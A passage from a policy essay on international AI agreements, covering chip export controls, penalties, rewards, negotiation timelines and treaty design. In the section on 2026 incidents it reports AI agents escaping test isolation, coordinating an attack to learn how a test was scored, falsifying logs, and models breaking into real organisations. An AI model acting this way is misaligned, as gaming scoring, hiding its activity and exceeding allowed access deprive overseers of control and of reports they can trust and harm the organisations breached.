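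Others smuggled them. In one case, according to an American indictment reported in dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, so the real ones could go to China unnoticed. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

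In 2024 Belfield cited most assessments as finding relatively little chip diversion. Later evidence makes that look too optimistic, at least if rented chips are counted. But the controls do hurt, since companies would not go to such trouble to get around them if Chinese chips were just as good.

The November 2026 rule targets rented computing power. Exporters need a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed for hidden clusters, that many chips would take about 15 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The rule can also apply to chips a data centre installed earlier, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Countries that tolerate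 evasion could face import restrictions. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". It is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

The rule also exposed a dispute within the American government. In its announcement, BIS (2026) stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of slowing tougher controls. Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that he had not wanted to damage relations with China. If the United States hesitates to damage relations with a rival it openly wants to stay ahead of, smaller countries would probably hesitate more.

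Companies had trouble knowing what the rules were. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export controls. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered the practice all along. A penalty deters poorly if those subject to it can't tell in advance what will trigger it.

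Revenue also complicates the policy, because the United States charges 25 per cent on eligible chip sales to China. In the minimum tax, revenue gives a government a reason to collect a penalty, but here it would give the government a reason to keep allowing sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of approved chips and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. If the charge applied to all of that quarter's sales, the government would have earned $600 million.

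None of this shows whether the threat of losing chips would make a state keep an AI agreement, because China could not regain access by accepting limits on AI. In the two-state example, a penalty of 1.5 could deter a state from racing alone because the state could avoid the penalty by holding back. If the state loses the chips whatever it does, mutual restraint is also worth 1.5 less, so racing alone is still better by 1. Export controls in this form can slow a rival, but they give it no reason to restrain itself.

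To turn the controls into an incentive, Washington would have to say what China must do to get the chips, then supply them if China did it. That would mean giving up some of the lead that the controls protect. Beijing would also have to believe that the next administration, or the same one a year later, would keep the bargain, and the reversals since 2022 give it little reason to believe that.

### When the target makes its own chips

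The penalty shrinks as the target learns to do without foreign chips. Suppose losing all its advanced chips would harm a state by 4 units, and the harm is proportional to the share of those chips it can't replace.

| Share of chips the state makes itself | Cost of denial | Expected cost with an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2 |
| 25% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

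A state gains 1 unit by racing alone instead of joining in mutual restraint. If it is sure to be caught and denied chips, that threat stops deterring it once it makes 75 per cent of its own chips. With an even chance of detection, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. If the gain from leading in AI were larger, denial would fail at even lower shares of domestic production.

Using the penalty also weakens it sooner, because a ban on Nvidia's best chips reserves the Chinese market for Chinese manufacturers, whose sales then pay for better products. Huawei already designs AI chips that the Chinese company SMIC makes without ASML's most advanced machines. Belfield wrote in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. Even if that is right, the countries that control the supply chain have limited time to exchange access for an agreement.

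Withholding chipmaking machines should work for longer than withholding chips. A country with its own chip designs still needs equipment to produce them in large numbers, and copying ASML's machines is probably harder than copying a chip. But existing factories keep running after a ban on new machines, so a ban is more useful for keeping a country dependent than for stopping a violation in progress.

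O'Keefe accepts that if China's chip industry succeeded, Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened unless China were a member. This is the main limit on chip denial, which constrains the second-strongest competitor much less than it constrains countries that couldn't compete at the frontier anyway.

### Penalising the United States

Chip denial is weaker still against the United States. Nvidia and most of the other leading designers of AI chips are American. Taiwan could in theory refuse to manufacture the chips, and the Netherlands could withhold the machines used to make them, but both depend on the United States for their security. An agreement that relied on the United States to punish violators would have no comparable penalty if the United States broke the rules.

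Earlier regimes suggest how other governments might respond if it did.

| State | What it did | How others responded |
|---|---|---|
| United States, minimum tax | Withdrew and threatened retaliatory taxes | Agreed to exempt American groups from the backstop rules |
| United States, WTO appeals | Blocked every new judge | Kept asking it to stop, and some set up a substitute |
| United States, Kyoto Protocol | Never ratified | Went ahead without it |
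| India, nuclear trade | Tested a bomb and stayed out of the NPT | Restricted sales, then exempted India in 2008 |
| North Korea, NPT | Left and tested a bomb | Imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons |

Other governments gave way to the United States on the minimum tax, partly because it could retaliate against their companies. They did not give way on WTO appeals, and some set up a substitute court. Neither response made the United States comply, but the court was still worthwhile because Brazil and the EU benefit from settling their own disputes even without the United States. By contrast, an AI limit without the United States would restrain the countries that are behind in AI but not the leader.

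Other governments may do more about AI than they did in these cases. The sums at stake in the minimum tax were modest for large economies, and some of the American complaints about WTO judges had merit. A government that thought an American project might kill its citizens would accept greater losses to stop it. The United States is also vulnerable to economic pressure. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons, and the two governments then negotiated a truce that eased measures on both sides. If each country controls something the other needs, each can penalise the other without an international enforcer. So far governments have used such threats to bargain over trade, and none has tied them to an AI limit.

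*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) argues that the punishment for breaking an AI agreement should exceed the advantage gained, which could be tremendous. The WTO allows only proportional retaliation, and no existing institution could impose a larger penalty on a state that had already gained such an advantage. Manheim suggests that a superintelligence might do so. If the public had clearly condemned treaty-breaking in advance, a well-aligned system might refuse to reward the people who broke a treaty to build it. He concedes that a badly aligned system might ignore that condemnation, but argues that building one would be self-defeating. However, the developers most likely to race are those who expect their system to obey them, and they would have little reason to fear this punishment.

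### Rewards

A reward can change the same choice by making restraint more valuable, as the Multilateral Fund did for poorer members of the Montreal Protocol. If 50 states comply in return for a benefit worth 1 unit a year each, those providing it pay 50 units a year, whereas nobody pays anything if the same states comply because they fear a penalty. Rewards cost most when an agreement succeeds, so a treaty that relies on them needs secure funding.

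The form of the reward also matters. O'Keefe lists subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity, training and cash. He warns that a recipient might break the agreement and keep what it had received. A supplier can end access to a model that runs in its own data centre, but it can't take back weights it has shared. Revocable access therefore serves as both a reward and a threat, although recipients may dislike it for that reason and prefer a less conditional offer from China.

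Existing American offers have other aims. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends giving partners useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing of their own. It supports secure data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to keep those countries from overtaking the United States. Such offers can attract members. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). But a country that joins for the technology has not necessarily agreed to limit anything, and a club that its leader runs for its own advantage will not reassure China.

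Help with safety is easier to offer a rival, since each side benefits if the other's systems are less likely to fail. Hatz reviews Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found, however, that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. General testing methods would be easier to share than safeguards that depend on how a particular model works.

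The largest reward would be a share in frontier AI itself. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments jointly back a single leading laboratory. This would address each country's fear of being left behind by the other. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, given the military value of frontier AI and the risk of espionage. Even if both governments joined, each would need some assurance that the other was not secretly running a second laboratory, and either could leave with what its researchers had learned.

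## Could an agreement come soon enough and keep up?

A joint laboratory, a chip registry and a cap on compute would all take time to negotiate, and frontier AI would keep changing in the meantime. Pessimists think this is enough to make a treaty fail, because diplomacy takes years while some measures of AI ability double in months. Optimists reply that frightened governments have written binding rules in under a year, and that a treaty doesn't have to move as fast as the technology as long as it takes effect before the danger arrives.

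### How long the precedents took

For each regime, the table measures time from two starting points, an early warning or proposal and the start of work on the agreement that governments eventually reached. Figures are rounded to the nearest half-year. The minimum tax has no single treaty, so the table dates its agreement to the political deal of October 2021.

| Regime | Counting from | Years to agreement | Years to operation |
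|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Molina and Rowland's hypothesis, 1974 | 13 | 14.5 |
| Montreal Protocol | Formal talks on the protocol, December 1986 | 1 | 2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Baruch Plan, 1946 | 22 | 23.5 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | First American and Soviet drafts, 1965 | 3 | 4.5 |
| WTO | American proposal for a world trade organisation, 1945 | 48.5 | 49 |
| WTO | Start of the Uruguay Round of trade talks, 1986 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
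| Minimum tax | OECD report on harmful tax competition, 1998 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Minimum tax | OECD proposal for a minimum tax, 2019 | 2.5 | 5 |

The longer counts include the time it took governments to want an agreement, while the shorter ones mostly cover bargaining and drafting. Using Montreal's quick final talks as a model for AI leaves out that earlier stage, which AI is still in, since neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a limit. The longer counts can also mislead, because a count that runs from the Baruch Plan to the NPT starts with a very different idea from the one governments eventually agreed on.

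Using Montreal's longer count and starting from the Bletchley summit in 2023, an AI agreement would enter into force in 2038. Using the shorter counts, it would enter into force between 2029 and 2035 if formal talks on limits opened in January 2027.

Even those dates may be optimistic, because the table leaves out talks that never finished. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* traces UN discussions of autonomous weapons back to 2013, and efforts to negotiate a binding treaty recently suffered a setback. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that governments have extended the talks to 2028.

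A former OECD chief of staff is more hopeful in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. She recalls that governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and a task force against money laundering in 1989. Both began as small groups of mostly friendly countries, so they are better evidence of how fast allies can act than of how fast rivals can.

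### The pace of AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with 50 per cent success, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of a little over four months at 80 per cent success.

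In May, METR estimated that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The table starts from 16 hours and applies each doubling time over the two years between the start of formal talks on the Montreal Protocol and the protocol's entry into force.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Length of task at the end |
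|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 256-fold | About two working years |
| 4 months | 64-fold | About six working months |
| 6.5 months | 13-fold | About five working weeks |

These are extrapolations, and the trend could slow before then. The measurements come mainly from software tasks with clear criteria for success, and danger doesn't rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can handle. Measurement errors matter less. In March METR corrected its method, which cut recent models' scores by up to 20 per cent, equivalent to about a month of progress at the fastest rate.

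Forecasts differ far more than the measurements do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder (2026). In July the forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 among its experts, assuming such AI arrives this century, but it uses a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also warned that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress.

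These forecasts concern different events, and they leave diplomats very different amounts of time. If Clark is right, talks that opened in January 2027 would probably finish too late even at Montreal's quickest pace. Talks that took as long as the NPT's, on the shorter count, would finish about a year before the Metaculus date, while talks as long as the WTO's would miss it. If the institute's experts are right, negotiators could be deadlocked for a decade and still finish in time. An early agreement that slowed development could also delay the forecast events, so a crude limit reached in 2028 might be worth more than a careful one reached in 2033.

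### Whether shocks shorten the process

The nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, and by then a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. States at the IAEA adopted a convention on early notification on 26 September, and it took effect a month later. It requires a government to tell the IAEA and affected countries about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border, including where and when it happened. Governments can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

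Several things made this speed possible. Chatham House credits the IAEA with providing a place to negotiate and notes that Cold War tensions had previously blocked binding rules. The IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985, which gave the drafters a starting point, and only three states had to consent for the convention to take effect. Rules on running reactors safely took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties.

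The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a similar effect. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. That August, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But the three powers had been negotiating since 1958, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954. The crisis helped the three powers finish, but they settled for less than a full ban. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

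In both cases, governments agreed more readily to warn each other than to limit themselves. A state can report an accident without giving up its reactors or weapons, but a limit takes away something it wants. Quick agreement on warnings is therefore weak evidence that limits will follow.

Other crises have produced less. Chatham House compares three:

- The financial crisis of 2008 led to extensive new banking rules. It hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to respond.
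- The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reformed its handling of cyber emergencies, but little international regulation followed, because no international institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.
- The COVID-19 pandemic killed more than 7 million people by official counts. Governments argued about its origin, distrusted one another's experts and competed for vaccines, and they still have no robust international system for the next such crisis.

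The number of deaths therefore does not predict how much governments will agree. Chatham House expects the best results when the harm is undeniable, affects all the major powers alike and occurs in a field that already has trusted experts and institutions. It adds that the opportunity is brief, because attention fades and opponents regroup.

### The AI incidents of 2026

METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. In August it reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board during a security test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents also falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached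 a government health data portal.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, with the earliest break-in in April (Anadolu Agency, 2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman also wanted rapid reporting, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered weaknesses. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that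 the United States rejected international controls, while China called for shared governance.

On 9 November President Macron of France brought governments and companies together to issue the Paris Call. The signatories promised to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). Developers promised to allow independent evaluation and to build in ways of shutting their systems down. Macron later counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain market access (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked effective means of enforcement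 (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to it.

The US-China incident channel doesn't belong on this list, because the idea predates the July attack. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported in May that the two governments were already discussing an emergency channel. American officials attributed the discussions to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical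 and turned to export controls. A demonstration of what a model could do therefore seems to have brought the two sides together before any serious accident did.

So far, states have responded to the incidents more as they did to WannaCry than to Chernobyl. They adopted a binding text within five months of Chernobyl, but by early December, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, they had only several declarations and a channel with no agreed threshold for using it. The incidents caused no known deaths, the best-documented victim was an American company, and there was no AI agency with a draft convention ready.

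Whether governments must report events like these could depend on the threshold. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover Hugging Face. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under that standard, the two governments might not have had to report the July attack.

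The incidents could still matter later. If governments used the coming year to agree on definitions and draft a notification convention, they would have a text ready for the next shock. More than 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, have already proposed common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency for frontier AI, according to IPS Journal.

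### Keeping the rules current

An agreement signed in time could still become outdated within a few years, particularly if it relied on a fixed compute limit. States can plan for this in several ways, which differ in how often each state has to consent.

Delegation is the fastest way to update a treaty. Under Montreal's adjustment procedure, a majority can tighten limits for everyone. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, many technical changes become binding unless more than a third of members, or members with at least half the world's shipping tonnage, object. Suppose a treaty has 20 members, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of approving an update. The update has a 12 per cent chance of passing if all must approve, but a chance above 99 per cent if blocking it takes seven objections.

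Similarly, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the compute limit, which could also bind a state to a rule it opposed. Delegation also helps much less in a treaty between the United States and China alone, because a majority of two parties requires both to agree. The two countries could agree in advance on a formula, such as cutting the limit by two-thirds each year, but the formula would be wrong if algorithms improved faster or slower than expected.

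A framework convention asks for consent in stages. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a convention that would set objectives and principles, with separate protocols on subjects such as safety, military use and sharing benefits. States could adopt the urgent protocols first and leave new institutions out of the convention itself to save time. A core group could start the safety protocol, which would eventually have to cover every country. It would sort AI systems by risk:

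| Assessed risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No international restriction |
| Manageable | National licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Prohibited until adequate safety measures exist |

The tiers are defined by risk rather than compute, so better algorithms would not make them obsolete. Politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and scientists would assess each system. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear plants, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. But engineers can estimate that chance from the known ways a reactor fails, and nobody has a comparably reliable method for AI. The scientists' judgment would therefore decide what a country could build, and a government whose system they judged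 too risky might doubt their independence.

Under a framework convention, each state can refuse each protocol, so the convention preserves consent but doesn't guarantee speed. The Vienna Convention led to a working protocol on ozone in under four years, but the climate convention opened for signature in 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005. A convention can also let governments claim progress while the difficult protocol stalls.

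An expiry date makes an agreement easier to accept, since a state that dislikes the results can let it lapse. The NPT's members at first committed for only 25 years, then extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. New START, by contrast, ended when its single extension ran out. An AI agreement that expired after two years would force negotiators to revisit outdated terms, but it would also let either leading state end the restraint by doing nothing, perhaps just as it was about to pull ahead.

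MIRI's draft and the strictest tier of the safety protocol would keep their bans in place until safety is proven, with no fixed end date. This prevents a ban from lapsing while the danger remains, but governments would have to give up a technology for a period nobody can estimate. Two rivals that rejected those terms might still accept a short, renewable limit, provided they began negotiating its successor as soon as it took effect.
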